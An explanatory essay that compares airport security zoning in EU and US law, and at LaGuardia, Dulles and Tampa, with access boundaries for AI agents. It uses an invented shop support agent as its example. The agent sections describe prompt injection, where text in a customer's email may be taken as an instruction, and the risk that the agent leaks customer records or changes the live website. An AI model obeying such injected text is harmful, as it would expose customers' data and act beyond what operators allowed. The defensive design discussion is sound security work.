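# Airport Security Boundaries and the Design of Separate Zones for AI Systems with Privileged Access

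## How airports are divided and what an AI agent can reach

Airports divide their land and buildings into zones with different access rules. Anyone may enter the check-in hall, only people with a boarding card or a work pass may go on to the departure lounge, and no passenger may walk onto a runway. At each crossing between zones, a guard, a card reader or a scanner makes a check.

Engineers who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar layout problem. Some of these systems, known as agents, look up records, send messages, move money and change software on somebody's behalf. Whoever runs an agent has to decide which resources it may access and what should happen before it does. One answer is to sort computing resources into zones too, with checks between them. Airports are a natural comparison because regulators publish much of the rulebook and because strangers and staff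 cross the same boundaries all day. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a file copied across a boundary ends up on both sides, whereas a passenger who goes through a checkpoint leaves the hall. Little published work explores the parallel in depth, so readers need to distinguish what aviation law requires from what the analogy only suggests.

### From the kerb to the aircraft

A passenger flying from a large European airport with one suitcase is landside at the kerb and in the hall where she hands over the suitcase. *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008), the European Union's framework law on aviation security, defines airside as "the movement area of an airport, adjacent terrain and buildings or portions thereof" to which the airport restricts access. The movement area is the ground that aircraft use to take off, land, taxi and park. Landside is defined as those parts of an airport,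 with adjacent terrain and buildings, "that are not airside". The words "or portions thereof" let the boundary run through the middle of a terminal.

Next she shows her boarding card and goes through screening, a search of her and her cabin bag for weapons, explosives and other prohibited articles. She then enters three legal zones at once: airside, a security restricted area, and a critical part of that area. The European Union defines a security restricted area as the area of airside where further security standards apply besides restricted access. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which turns the framework into detailed rules, lists what each of the two inner zones must include at a minimum. A security restricted area must include at least the places open to screened departing passengers, the places where their screened hold baggage passes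 or waits, and the stands where aircraft park for boarding or loading. A critical part must include at least every place that those passengers or bags can reach.

Because the lists overlap so heavily, the extra zone matters mostly for staff screening. Guards need to screen only a random selection of workers entering a security restricted area, but they must screen every worker entering a critical part. The size threshold fits this reading, because it counts badge holders rather than flights or passengers. In 2015 the European Commission required critical parts only at airports where more than 40 people held identity cards for the security restricted area, and by April 2020 it had raised the number to 60. At a very small airport, then, the security restricted area may be the innermost zone.

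From the gate, the passenger walks down a jetway or rides a bus to the aircraft. Under these rules, jetways, buses, baggage carts and aircraft count as parts of the airport, so the critical part continues without a gap to her seat. Her suitcase goes through a sorting hall and across the apron (the paved area where aircraft park), and that route is also a critical part. The one exception is for what the European Commission calls "secured baggage", meaning screened bags that have been physically protected so that nobody can put anything into them. The rooms they pass through need not count as critical on account of these bags.

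Zones can also be temporary, but their status has to last at least as long as the activity that justifies it. A stand may be a security restricted area while an aircraft boards in the morning and ordinary airside at night, so an architect's drawing can't fully show how an airport is divided. Just before such a zone comes into force again, staff must search any parts that may be contaminated, that is, where something unchecked may be present.

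### The American zones

The United States divides its airports differently and uses other names for the areas, under the oversight of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil Aviation Security* (2002) defines four areas. The sterile area gives passengers access to boarding aircraft, and people generally enter it through screening. The secured area lies beyond it and is where airlines board and unload passengers and sort and load baggage. The air operations area includes the ground where aircraft move and park, along with loading ramps and safety areas, but excludes the secured area. The security identification display area (SIDA) includes the secured area and may include others. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit body, describes a SIDA as an area where people must wear appropriate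 identification.

Place by place, the two vocabularies match only roughly.

| Place | European zones | American zones |
|---|---|---|
| Kerb and check-in hall | Landside | None of the four |
| Departure lounge and gate | Airside, security restricted area and critical part | Sterile area |
| Baggage sorting hall | Airside, security restricted area and critical part | Secured area and SIDA |
| Stand where an aircraft boards | Airside and security restricted area; critical part wherever screened passengers or bags can reach | Secured area and SIDA |
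| Taxiway and runway | Airside at least | Air operations area, at some airports also SIDA |

In the European system, every critical part lies within a security restricted area, and every security restricted area lies airside. However, the European Union also allows demarcated areas, which have their own access controls to separate aircraft under alternative, locally set measures from aircraft under the full standards.

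The American zones overlap rather than nest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airport Security* (2002) requires every secured area to be a SIDA, along with every place where cargo sits after a carrier has accepted it. With TSA approval, an airport may also extend the SIDA over part or all of its air operations area, which lies beside the secured area, and GAO auditors noted that some airports include all of it. The overlap is workable because SIDA rules apply to people. According to *Recommended Guidelines for Airport Security Planning, Design, and Construction* (2021), design guidance from PARAS, a US research programme on airport security, the rules require visible identity cards, training and background checks but no control of the doors. The doors come under the rules of whatever other zone covers the same ground.

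An American airport may subdivide further by having several SIDAs or by letting a given worker through only certain doors of one. Some boundaries barely obstruct movement. PARAS lists painted lines, pavement edges, rows of trees and geographic coordinates among the things that can mark a boundary, although the European Commission requires a visible physical obstruction between landside and airside.

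Neither scheme orders its zones simply from less trusted to more trusted. In Europe, passengers are allowed into the innermost zone, the critical part, without the background check that workers need for unescorted access. The runway, where passengers may never set foot, may be classed only as airside. The critical part is the cleanest zone because everyone and everything in it should have passed a security check. That is different from being the zone where a mistake would do the most harm, or the zone that only trusted people may enter. Anyone who draws an "inner zone" for software would have to decide which of these qualities it should have.

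### What an agent can reach

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. The model is usually a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so engineers connect it to ordinary software that runs tools for it. Tools are functions outside the model, such as a database query or a payment. The software gives the model its task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model produces either a final answer or a request that names a tool and supplies details such as a customer number. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. A long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

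Most important tools require a credential, a secret or token that proves the right to use a resource. Often the surrounding software holds the credential and attaches it to the request, so the model can trigger a payment without the password ever appearing in its text. Either way, the payment system processes a request with a valid credential, regardless of what led to it.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and programs the software inside it can reach, so an agent can run unfinished code there without breaking anything outside. A privileged environment is one where actions can expose secrets or change important systems.

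The loop combines the operator's instructions, the results of earlier steps, and the contents of any email or web page that a tool has fetched into one stream of text. Developers can mark where each passage came from, but the model may still treat a sentence in the fetched material as an instruction. Such a sentence is called a prompt injection. Anyone who can get text to the model can attempt one without a password or account.

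Suppose that an online shop runs an agent on its support desk, with four tools.

- Through the mailbox the agent reads whatever customers send, attachments included, and sends its replies. Anyone who knows the address can put text here.
- Through the customer database it reads names, addresses, orders and past payments. It can look but not edit.
- Through the refund tool it moves money from the shop to a customer.
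- Through the deployment tool it reads the error logs and the code of the shop's website, and it can put a corrected version of that code live for every visitor.

One morning, a customer writes to an online shop to say it has charged him twice. The shop's AI agent looks up the order, finds two payments, refunds one and replies. That afternoon, thirty people report that the checkout page has stopped working. The agent reads the logs, writes a fix, tests it in a sandbox with made-up customer data, and deploys it. This work is useful, and each tool the agent uses seems modest on its own.

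The tools together give the agent more access than the list suggests. Because the agent can read the customer database and send email, it could send customer records outside the company. The website presumably writes to the same database when a customer changes an address, so code that the agent deploys could alter records that its query tool only lets it read. An inventory of an agent's access has to include what its output can do when another system runs it, which the permissions on the individual tools will not show.

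With these terms one can begin to pair parts of the airport with parts of the system.

| In the AI system | At the airport | Why they seem alike | Where the likeness strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public input, such as a customer's email | Landside | Anyone can turn up there | The email's text ends up in the same stream as the agent's orders |
| Privileged environment, such as the live website | Airside | The operator restricts access because actions inside can do damage | Its edge is a matter of settings, which someone can change in seconds |
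| Tool call | Crossing | It gives the operator a definite place for a check | A request goes one way and data come back the other |
| Credential | Badge | It proves a right to enter | A copy of a secret usually works as well as the original |

The pairs are inferences from structure and have no authority in aviation law. AI appears in the European Union's framework regulation only as a feature of security equipment. A 2024 amendment requires officials who write specifications for equipment that contains AI to take account of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The rules on access to airside cover people and vehicles, not software.

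### Passenger or employee

The table has no row for the support agent because the agent resembles a passenger in some respects and a baggage handler in others. Like a passenger, it brings in material from the public side, and that material may contain something harmful that the agent did not put there, just as someone may have tampered with a traveller's bag. Like a baggage handler, it has standing credentials, crosses the same boundary repeatedly, and is employed to handle things that no outsider should touch.

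Airports keep passengers and workers under separate rules. Guards at the entrance to a security restricted area in Europe must make reasonably sure that a boarding card is valid, and for a staff card they must also check that it belongs to the person carrying it. GAO auditors explain that passengers at American airports may not enter the secured area, a SIDA or the air operations area without an escort, while workers can enter the sterile area through the passenger checkpoint or other doors that the airport controls. Workers may also use tools in the sterile area that passengers could not have there, as long as their duties require the tools and they do not bring them in through the checkpoint. According to PARAS, the card-reader systems on staff doors are not designed to control passengers.

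Some people belong to both groups. Under American rules, a baggage handler who is flying off on holiday must go through the TSA checkpoint with whatever she means to carry on board, and must then remain in the sterile area, even though she has a badge. An airport can treat her as only a passenger for that trip because she works and travels at different times. The support agent switches roles within a single task, reading a stranger's email and using the refund credential a second later. An engineer could restrict it to either reading email or issuing refunds in any one task, but it would then do its job poorly.

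There are five views of what a boundary should do, and the choice among them depends largely on which resemblance between airports and AI systems one takes more seriously. The first holds that organisations make the boundary through the way people divide responsibility and do their work, and that the fence or software setting is secondary. The second separates what changes often from what should stay fixed, so that adding a shop to the terminal or a tool to the agent leaves the essential protections unchanged. The third, the classic checkpoint, puts one firm boundary around whatever matters and checks everything that crosses it. The fourth, zero trust, grants no access based on location inside a network and authorises each request separately. The fifth, information-flow control, labels data by source and sensitivity and restricts their use by label, wherever the data are.

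They disagree on four questions. The first is whether a check can recognise a danger that may look like an ordinary sentence. The second is whether data behave like passengers once they have crossed a boundary, or can be copied, merged and leaked in ways that passengers cannot. The third is how much of the harm comes from insiders, meaning the people, suppliers and programs that already have legitimate access. The fourth is whether a boundary holds up under daily pressure from people who need to get through it and are running late.

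## The view that organisations make the boundary

Scholars who hold this view describe an airport's boundary as socio-technical, meaning that walls, machines, rules, jobs and habits produce it together and none of them alone explains where it runs. A floor plan shows the walls and a regulation sets out the rules, but whether a particular object gets through also depends on who is on shift and what the staff usually allow.

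Kitchin and Dodge (2009), in *Airport code/spaces*, describe such a case from notes they took as passengers at several airports between January and April 2007. At one checkpoint, an X-ray operator scanned a man's bag twice, then called over a colleague, who emptied it and found a steel security cable a metre long. The colleague thought it could be used as a weapon, but the owner said he used it to lock his laptop to a desk. After a brief negotiation, he was allowed to keep it and advised not to pack it in his hand luggage next time. A nearby box of confiscated items held a hammer and a metal ruler, and the geographers thought another passenger might have lost the cable. As passengers, they could not see how much discretion the official's instructions allowed, so the decision may have been less improvised than it looked.

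Staff cannot make the boundary on their own either. Kitchin and Dodge use the term "code/space" for a place that stops working when its software does. Check-in was one, because airlines had given up manual check-in, partly for security reasons. If the computers crash, the hall becomes a waiting room, and nobody can cross even though the walls and staff are still in place.

### Why airports never settled on one design

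In *Landside | Airside* (2019), Victor Marquez argues that the boundary between landside and airside shapes an airport more than any other feature does. Marquez is an airport architect who later earned a doctorate in science and technology studies, a field that examines how social, political and cultural factors shape technology.

Marquez begins with railway stations. They look much alike around the world and mostly work well, which suggests that planners reached "design closure" early, meaning that experts agreed they had solved the basic problem and moved on. Airport planners never reached it. Marquez finds this odd, because airports coped well with changes in aircraft, including the switch from propellers to jets. He argues that the one obstacle to a standard airport is the conflict over where landside should end and airside begin.

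He had encountered that conflict at work. In 2006 he was in charge of designing an international terminal, and most of the planning meetings stalled when the group tried to draw the line, because everyone had an opinion about it. Before that, he had worked on the expansion of Toronto's Pearson airport, where he and his colleagues spent most of their time on simple coloured diagrams. Some showed which organisation symbolically owned an area, others the status of passengers and employees, and others where the shops stopped and the seats began. They pinned the sheets on top of one another and tried to agree on a single drawing that satisfied everyone. The hardest requirement, which took months of zoning, was to keep passengers flying to the United States apart from Canadians, and both apart from everyone else.

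Marquez looked for a theory of this and found little. The closest was the "boundary object", Star and Griesemer's 1989 term for something that links specialists from different fields. The airport line does bring together specialists, institutions and the state, so he borrows the term, but with a reservation. The experts involved don't regularly use the line as a shared concept, and his own team at Toronto was not aware that it was designing a boundary object.

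The stalled meetings are good evidence that people fight over the line, but not that it shapes an airport more than the length of the runway or the price of the land. A terminal architect is bound to deal with the line more often than the runway, so someone who plans runways might well name another feature as the biggest influence.

### LaGuardia and Dulles

Marquez tests the thesis on LaGuardia in New York, Dulles near Washington and Tampa in Florida, three airports whose designers, in his view, had to reinvent the airport. At Tampa, automated trains link two separated parts of the terminal.

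At early airfields, a fence separated the public from the aircraft. *From Airfield to Airport City* (Marquez, 2011) calls this boundary the "romantic borderline". Aerodromes were places of leisure, and people came to the fence to admire the machines. That arrangement came under threat as aircraft grew more sophisticated and airports more utilitarian. Meanwhile, politicians discovered how much publicity an airport could bring them. New York's officials wanted one that would surpass Newark's, in neighbouring New Jersey.

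Their airport opened on 2 December 1939, and according to Baruch College, the public paid a dime to watch the airliners take off and land. They watched from the Skywalk, an observation promenade that Southwest Airlines describes as running in a semicircle above the gates. The terminal was also one of the first to put arriving and departing passengers on different levels. Height now separated spectators from travellers at the edge of the airfield, where a fence had once kept both groups back.

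The designers seem to have had spectators in mind. According to *1939 New York Municipal Airport* (2013), a blog post on the terminal, the promenade had room for 5,000 visitors, while the apron could load fifteen 21-seat aircraft at once. That is 315 passengers, or about one for every sixteen spectators.

The designers of Dulles, which opened in 1962, were worried about how far passengers had to walk. Jets needed more room than propeller aircraft, so terminals had spread out to fit them. Time's *Modern Living Design for the Jet Age* quotes a woman at Atlanta's new airport who felt she had walked "halfway to New Orleans". The architect Eero Saarinen's team counted the steps from car to terminal and from terminal to gate, and Design Observer (2010) describes the solution as a small building and a motorised path.

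Passengers reached the aircraft by mobile lounge, a departure lounge on wheels. Dulles International Airport's *History of the Mobile Lounge* describes it as 54 feet long and 16 feet wide, with room for up to 102 passengers, 71 of them seated. It docked at the terminal, passengers walked in, and a driver drove it to the aircraft. *Time* reported a walk of 150 feet, with the aircraft parked half a mile away.

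Unusually, passengers crossed the apron without standing on it, because they rode in a vehicle whose sides formed a moving wall between them and the aircraft movement area. The boundary also included a door in the terminal and a driver who knew where to go.

The mobile lounge also had a fixed size. The Points Guy's *Did Washington Dulles get it right with the mobile lounge* explains that the designers had jets of about 100 seats in mind. From 1970, the Boeing 747 often carried more than 300 people, so one full aircraft needed at least three lounges. Dulles later used the vehicles as shuttles. Atlas Obscura's *The Lonely Ballad of the Dulles Airport Mobile Lounge* describes a shabby one on the run to Concourse D, with floor-to-ceiling poles for standing passengers.

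Both cases support the socio-technical view. Civic rivalry, paying spectators, long walks for passengers and the seating plan of the Boeing 707 all helped to decide where the boundary ran, and keeping attackers out hardly figured in either case. The cases give weaker support to Marquez's stronger thesis that the boundary shaped everything else. New York's officials wanted a spectacle and Saarinen's team wanted a short walk, and those aims shaped the boundary, so it looks more like a result of other pressures than a cause. Marquez himself lists congestion among the causes of full reinvention. He also chose airports where someone had redrawn the boundary from scratch, so his cases cannot show how much it matters at an airport that copied its layout from a neighbour.

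### Local boundaries and standard equipment

Marquez argues that boundaries take in the practices of the place where they stand, rather than being repeatable parts of a mechanism. He writes that airports are not clones, because the frontier between landside and airside captures many cultural differences. Toronto's three-way split is one such difference, and the difference between what may mark a boundary in Europe and in the United States may be another. Both examples are primarily matters of law, though, and "culture" may be too loose a word for what border treaties and regulators do.

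Geneva's airport complicates the claim. Klauser (2009), in *Interacting forms of expertise in security governance*, studied its surveillance cameras through eleven interviews with the people who planned, paid for, installed and used them. He found strong pressure towards sameness. Salesmen went door to door with more or less standard solutions, which they offered to Geneva simply because it was an airport. The police assumed that whatever worked in Zurich would work for them.

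The arrangement around the cameras was still local. Petty theft was a growing problem in the mid-1990s, and the police said they could afford neither more officers nor more equipment. The airport's managers offered to buy cameras if the police would provide someone to watch the screens. Thirteen went up in 1996, after police, technicians and the supplier had wheeled some around the building on a trolley to test the views. From then on the police used the system and the airport paid for it. In practice, the airport's technical service, which alone knew the building's wiring, filtered the police's requests. A senior member of that service said a supplier might talk the airport out of its first idea by pointing out that another solution would meet 80 per cent of the need at a quarter of the cost. Klauser found no formal agreement on how the police and the airport should work together.

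The Geneva cameras watched the check-in and arrivals halls, so the case is direct evidence about how airports acquire security equipment, but only indirect evidence about the boundary between landside and airside. It still suggests an amendment to Marquez. Airports may buy the same machines from the same vendors and end up with different boundaries, because different people pay for the machines, aim them and decide their purpose.

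In a later chapter called "The Liquid Airport", Marquez covers security, permeability (how easily people pass through an airport) and containment (how firmly it holds them). He discusses security as a paradigm that changes what people think an airport is, the international norms that followed, the limbo of people in transit and what he calls the "immaterial frontier". Kitchin and Dodge give a small example of a frontier with no wall in their notes. On one trip, a check-in agent handed Kitchin a boarding card marked "SSSS". Software had selected him for extra screening before he reached the checkpoint, where staff sent him to a separate line, tested the air around his clothes for explosives and swabbed everything in his bag.

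*Politics at the Airport* (2008), a collection edited by the political scientist Mark Salter, is mainly about this sorting of people. It covers no-fly lists, biometric identification, the privatisation of border control, and how states separate safe travellers from potentially dangerous ones. Marquez asks the architect's question of where the line runs through the building, while Salter's contributors ask who gets stopped at it and on whose authority. A zoning diagram will not show that two people at the same door can face very different boundaries.

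Peer Schouten's *Security as controversy* (2014) differs from Marquez on another point. On Christmas Day 2009, a passenger who had changed planes at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport tried to blow up an aircraft bound for Detroit. Schiphol had used body scanners on a large scale since 2007, but only for European flights. Within days of the attempt, Dutch officials were lobbying the European Commission, according to Future Airport's *Wave to the future of airport security scanning*. Schouten studies the aftermath without deciding beforehand what security is. He treats it as the outcome of a dispute in which the parties combine machines, rules and allies into something stable enough to present as the definitive solution. In Marquez's meetings it is fairly clear what a line is, and people disagree about where it should go, whereas Schouten's parties are also settling what would count as secure. This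 matters to anyone using either study as a guide, because on Schouten's approach there is no agreed target for judging a boundary until the argument is over.

### Who drew the support agent's boundary

None of these works deals with AI agents, so applying them to the online shop and its support agent is an inference. The shop and the history that follows are invented, though nothing in that history is unusual.

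Suppose an analyst needed monthly sales figures, and an engineer created a database account that could read every table because picking out the right ones would have taken an afternoon. Three years later, the support team wanted its AI agent to look up orders, and the engineer reused that account because it already existed and worked. The agent needs only one customer's orders at a time, but the access set up for the sales report also lets it read every customer's address.

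The refund tool came from the head of support, who was tired of waiting for the finance department to approve small sums. The mailbox connection came from a software supplier, which bundled permission to read with permission to send by default. The support agent got the deployment tool because the website team had nobody on duty at night and wanted an agent that could repair the checkout page, and the support agent was already running.

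Each of these choices made somebody's work easier and was reasonable at the time. But nobody requested or approved the most worrying thing about the agent, which is that it reads strangers' email and can also change the live website. Kitchin and Dodge write that airport software, which has many owners and a complicated set of contracts, has "accreted over time to no set master plan". The shop's permissions also built up without a master plan.

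Permissions probably accumulate faster than terminals do. An unused corridor takes up floor space that an airport could rent out, so a manager will eventually ask what it is for, but an unused database permission costs nothing and goes unnoticed unless someone looks for it. However, the shop can list every permission its agent holds in a few minutes and, if it keeps logs, see when the agent last used each one, whereas Klauser had to interview people to reconstruct who did what with twenty cameras. The logs won't show why anyone granted a permission, so the shop would also have to ask people about that.

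### From description to advice

An engineer might find all this interesting but of no use in deciding whether an agent should keep its deployment tool. Knowing that the website team once wanted the tool does not tell her whether it should stay, because a history can explain how a boundary was drawn without showing that it was drawn well. Some of the scholars would not dispute this. Bulley and Johnson state in *Ethics at the Airport Border* that they offer no account of how the airport ought to be. There is also a danger that if everybody made the boundary, nobody has to answer for it. Klauser found it hard to say who was accountable for Geneva's cameras.

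Defenders can reply that anyone who sets a boundary needs to know who can enforce it. Geneva's police could not extend their camera system without the airport's money and technicians, so an order to the police alone would have achieved little. The shop has the same problem. Its head of support may agree to narrow what the agent can read, but the permission belongs to an old reporting account, and only the engineer can change it. If the engineer has left, her successor may not know that the agent uses the account, or may cut the account's access and break the monthly sales report.

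A good design can also change while it is being built. *Materialities between security and privacy* (2015) traces how the definition of the problem changed from stage to stage as airport body scanners were developed. The scanners were introduced partly to avoid stigmatising people and intruding on their privacy, yet they could end up doing both. A correct specification at the start was not enough, because each group that took over the work understood the task a little differently. An AI agent's permissions similarly pass between groups, from the manager who asks for a tool to the engineer who connects it and the supplier who sets the defaults.

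The reply answers the charge that the view is useless, but not the rest of the objection. The engineer now knows whom to call before Monday, and which permissions are leftovers that she can probably remove without anyone objecting. But the website team still relies on the deployment tool at night. Before removing it, she has to judge whether a small chance that a stranger's email leads to a change in the live website is worse than a checkout page that stays broken until morning, and she can't learn that from the history of the permissions.

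## The case for separating what changes from what stays

People who hold the second view would treat any decision about whether the support agent should keep its deployment tool as temporary, because they expect the answer to change with the model, the website and the staff. They would build the shop's system so that an engineer can remove or replace a tool without disturbing the rest. For them, a boundary's main purpose is to stop a change on one side from forcing a change on the other.

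Tampa International Airport in Florida is built to separate what changes from what stays. It is the third airport Marquez chose to show that the security boundary shapes everything else.

### Tampa's hub and satellites

By 1962 more than a million passengers a year were using Tampa's airport, and the number of airlines there had grown from four to ten. The Hillsborough County Aviation Authority began planning a new terminal. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tampa Airport suits travelers*, written nine years after the terminal opened, describes how two consulting firms spent six months surveying other airports and indexing their strengths and weaknesses. They arrived at a layout like a spoked wheel. The hub is the landside building, with parking, ticketing and baggage claim. Around it are satellite buildings, where passengers board and crews refuel and service the aircraft. Driverless electric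 shuttles on raised concrete tracks connect the hub to the satellites. Tampa calls each satellite an "Airside" and gives it a letter, so the word there refers to a building rather than the legal zone.

The authority had told its architects, Reynolds, Smith & Hills, that nobody should have to walk more than 700 feet (about 210 metres) from car to aircraft. Passengers at Chicago's O'Hare could face a walk of 1,735 feet. St. Pete Catalyst's *The ‘new’ Tampa International Airport is turning 50; got memories?* reproduces an advertisement from 11 April 1971, four days before the terminal opened, that promised the public the 700-foot limit.

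Gus Paras, who managed the project for the architects, said in an interview with Tampa International Airport (2014) that the 700-foot limit "really drove that design". He said the satellites were also put in separate buildings because "we felt expansion would occur at the airsides", and the authority would want to build more of them. George Bean, the airport's director, had made a similar point in a 1960s television interview that FOX 13's *WTVT's Lost Archives* recovered. "You can add a new airside and that's the flexibility," he said, or remove one and design another to suit the aircraft of the day.

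His successors have demolished all four original satellites. After Eastern Airlines went out of business, the airport tore down the airline's building, Airside B, to make room for baggage sorting. The old shuttle track still crosses the approach road but connects to nothing, according to Tampa International Airport's *A trip back in time* (2025). New buildings replaced Airside E in 2002 and Airside C in 2005. Airside D, the last of the originals, came down in 2007.

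A new Airside D is now going up on the same site. According to the local public broadcaster WUSF (2026), the authority's board has approved the final design, which has 16 gates and an estimated cost of $1.528 billion. The whole airport cost between $81 million and $85 million in 1971, depending on the source. The builders expect to finish late in 2028, and the new airside should open to the public in 2029, a year later than Tampa International Airport (2025) forecast when workers broke up the old concrete.

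By then the site will have stood without a satellite for 22 years, so Bean's flexibility was neither quick nor cheap. But it let the authority demolish one part while the others kept working. The hub has lasted longer than all four of its first satellites, and the airport handles about 25 million passengers a year, the top of the range that the original master plan allowed for. This is fairly good evidence for the designers' approach, though it comes from a single airport, and nobody knows how well an ordinary terminal would have worked on the same land.

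Shuchi, Drogemuller and Buys write in *A conceptual design framework to incorporate flexibility in airport terminals* that architects have applied flexible design widely to homes and commercial buildings but not to airport terminals, even though new technology and regulations keep forcing terminals to change. The researchers want floor plans that can adapt inside a building, and they base these plans on the stages of a passenger's journey. Tampa is not a clear exception, because it adapted mostly by demolition.

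### A boundary with a second job

Neither Paras nor Bean mentioned security as a reason for the split. When the terminal opened in April 1971, American airports had no universal screening. According to Koerner's *The Year of the Skyjacker*, travellers in 1972 could still walk from kerb to gate without showing a boarding pass. Hijackers seized at least 130 commercial flights in the United States from 1968 to 1972. The Federal Aviation Administration issued a screening rule in February 1972, but airlines could satisfy it with a behavioural profile alone. Stricter emergency rules followed on 5 December 1972, according to the US National Academies. Physical screening of every passenger became mandatory on 5 January 1973, almost 21 months after the Tampa terminal opened.

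So a boundary that the architects had drawn for growth and short walks also had to be used for security. It was partly suited to this, because passengers could reach each satellite only by shuttle. But the screening boundary doesn't quite match the architects' boundary. According to Tampa International Airport's *Security Information*, the checkpoints are at the satellites, and only ticketed passengers may go past the shuttle entrances in the hub. Passengers therefore show their tickets before the shuttle ride and are screened after it, so those riding out to a satellite have tickets but have not yet been screened.

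Putting the checkpoints in the satellites keeps fast-changing equipment in the buildings that are easier to replace. *Tampa International opens new security checkpoint* (Bielby, 2025) notes that the present Airside E predates the TSA, although it opened only in 2002. In March 2025 the airport gave it a new checkpoint with seven lanes in place of six. WUSF's *Your shoes can stay on during TSA screenings* (2025) reported that Airside A got its own enlarged checkpoint a month later, with new computed tomography scanners in five of its seven lanes. The drawback is that the airport has to rebuild each satellite's checkpoint separately. A single checkpoint in the hub would need only one rebuilding, but the work would be in every passenger's way.

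### The hub changed too

At Tampa International Airport, the public side has changed as well as the restricted side. In 1980, the only expansion scheduled for the next decade was on the public side, or landside, where the engineers had made the structure strong enough for up to three more levels of parking. A later renovation added 55,000 square feet to the floor where passengers board the shuttles, according to HOK (2019), the architecture firm behind it. To make space for a food court, the builders pushed back the four working shuttle lobbies and removed the disused one for Airside D. The new Airside D will need a shuttle connection again, and it will have a new shuttle system and guideway, according to the airport's *Airside D at TPA*.

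Even the founding requirement of a short walk from car to aircraft has not held. Tour Tampa Bay Architecture's *Tampa International Airport* puts that walk at about 1,000 feet today.

Airport security rules change faster than airport buildings. The European Commission amended the European Union's detailed 2010 regulation 20 times before replacing it in 2015, roughly once every three or four months. The replacement has kept changing too. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) revised the rules on crew cards, vehicle passes and the firms that supply airport shops, among other things.

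The part of Tampa's design that has lasted is its layout, a central hub with a shuttle link to each of the surrounding sites. This layout belongs to neither the public zone nor the restricted one. An engineer borrowing from Tampa should therefore group the parts of a system by how soon they will need replacing, and should expect these groups to differ from those based on who may enter.

### Zones that expire

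Some airport zones last only a few hours, such as a parking stand that becomes a security restricted area for the morning's boarding. European rules require staff to search any parts of the stand that could be contaminated, and to do so immediately before the stricter access rules take effect.

The word "immediately" matters because a search at midnight is weak evidence that a stand is still clear at six if anyone with an airside pass could have crossed it in the meantime. The same reasoning applies to searches after a breach. An aircraft that has had its own security search doesn't need a second one for the zone.

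The 2026 amendment did not change that rule, but it added a similar limit for private pilots on non-commercial flights. They may enter a security restricted area to fly their aircraft out, or to maintain it "for the time strictly necessary". They may go only to the place where it is parked and along the route there.

An operator can delete an AI agent's sandbox at the end of a task and build another from a saved recipe, whereas airport staff can search an aircraft stand but can't rebuild it every day. Rebuilding the sandbox removes anything harmful left inside without anyone having to find it. This works only if nobody copies files across from the old sandbox and the recipe is clean, because a compromised recipe would reproduce the problem in every new sandbox.

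### Fixed connections for agents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built an agent service along these lines. The company's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that its engineers first put everything in one container, a self-contained software environment that held the record of the task, the program that runs the loop between model and tools, and the space where the model's code ran. When a container failed, the record of the task was lost. The model's code also ran in the same container as the credentials, so a successful prompt injection could have exposed them.

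The engineers then split the container into parts that communicate through fixed interfaces, meaning agreed forms for requests and replies. They moved the record to a log outside the container, where software can add entries but not change earlier ones. The loop program now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. If the sandbox fails, the model receives an error and can request a new one, which the service builds from a standard recipe. If the loop program crashes, a new copy reads the log and continues from the last event. For custom tools, credentials stay in a separate vault. An intermediary program fetches the right credential and makes the call, so neither the sandbox nor the loop program holds it.

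Anthropic's engineers compare this separation to an operating system, whose command for reading a file works equally well on a disk pack from the 1970s and a modern drive. They fix the interface without specifying what is behind it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* adds that an operator can reconstruct a whole run from its log at any point.

The company is describing its own product, and it gives figures for speed (the median wait for the first piece of a reply fell by about 60 per cent) but none for security. Still, the reasoning about credentials doesn't depend on trusting the company, because code can't read a secret that its environment can't reach. The code can still misuse anything the intermediary will do on request.

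Anthropic's fixed part, like Tampa's hub, turned out not to be permanent. The engineers say they started with one container because earlier models could not manage several environments at once. Their layout relied on an assumption about the model, so they had to redraw it when better models arrived.

### Replacing the support agent's model

Suppose the online shop adopts this design and then wants a newer model for its support agent. It replaces the model and its sandbox but keeps the tool interfaces, the identity system and the audit log. We have to infer which permissions it should revoke at the same time, but European airports have rules for two comparable changes.

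A worker must return her identity card immediately if she changes employer or her need for access changes, and the issuer must disable the card at once if it is electronic. A baggage handler who joins a rival firm must hand in her card even if she will load the same aircraft on the same stand. The rules for vehicle passes are stricter. Each pass is specific to one vehicle, and an electronic pass must be fixed to that vehicle so that nobody can transfer it. A new baggage tug needs its own pass even if it pulls the same carts as the old one. By analogy, the shop's permissions belong to the model that earned them, and a replacement starts with none, even if it does the same job.

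On the evening of the change, the engineer stops giving the agent new tasks and prepares to cancel its credentials. The analyst's sales report depends on the old reporting account, so she keeps the account and removes only the agent's access. She then deletes the sandbox, builds a new one and creates a new identity, so that the log will show which model made each request. Then she grants permissions one at a time.

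| Permission | When the old model leaves | Terms for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the mailbox | Lapses | Granted on the first day, since the agent is useless without it |
| Send replies | Lapses | A person approves each draft at first |
| Read customer records | Lapses, including the access to every table | Granted on the first day, for one customer's orders at a time |
| Make refunds | Lapses | A low limit, which rises if staff agree with its decisions on past cases |
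| Deploy website code | Lapses | Granted last, for one night at a time, with the website team's approval |
| Add entries to the log | Stays, because the surrounding software holds it | No change |

The log is kept partly so that the new model can pick up unfinished tasks, but it contains everything the old model read, including any prompt injection in a customer's email. The log may therefore be contaminated even though the engineer's sandbox is clean. She could start the open cases afresh, but the new model would still have to read the same emails.

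The process also leaves the agent with reduced permissions after each model change. If the shop changes models every three months and takes two weeks to restore full permissions, this is about 15 per cent of the agent's time, and on some of those nights nobody can repair the checkout page. A sensible engineer might let fewer permissions lapse for a minor update, but she would first need to know that there had been one. If the supplier improves the model without changing its name, the shop won't know to let any permissions lapse, so it should insist on a fixed version or on notice of changes.

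### What a fixed interface hides

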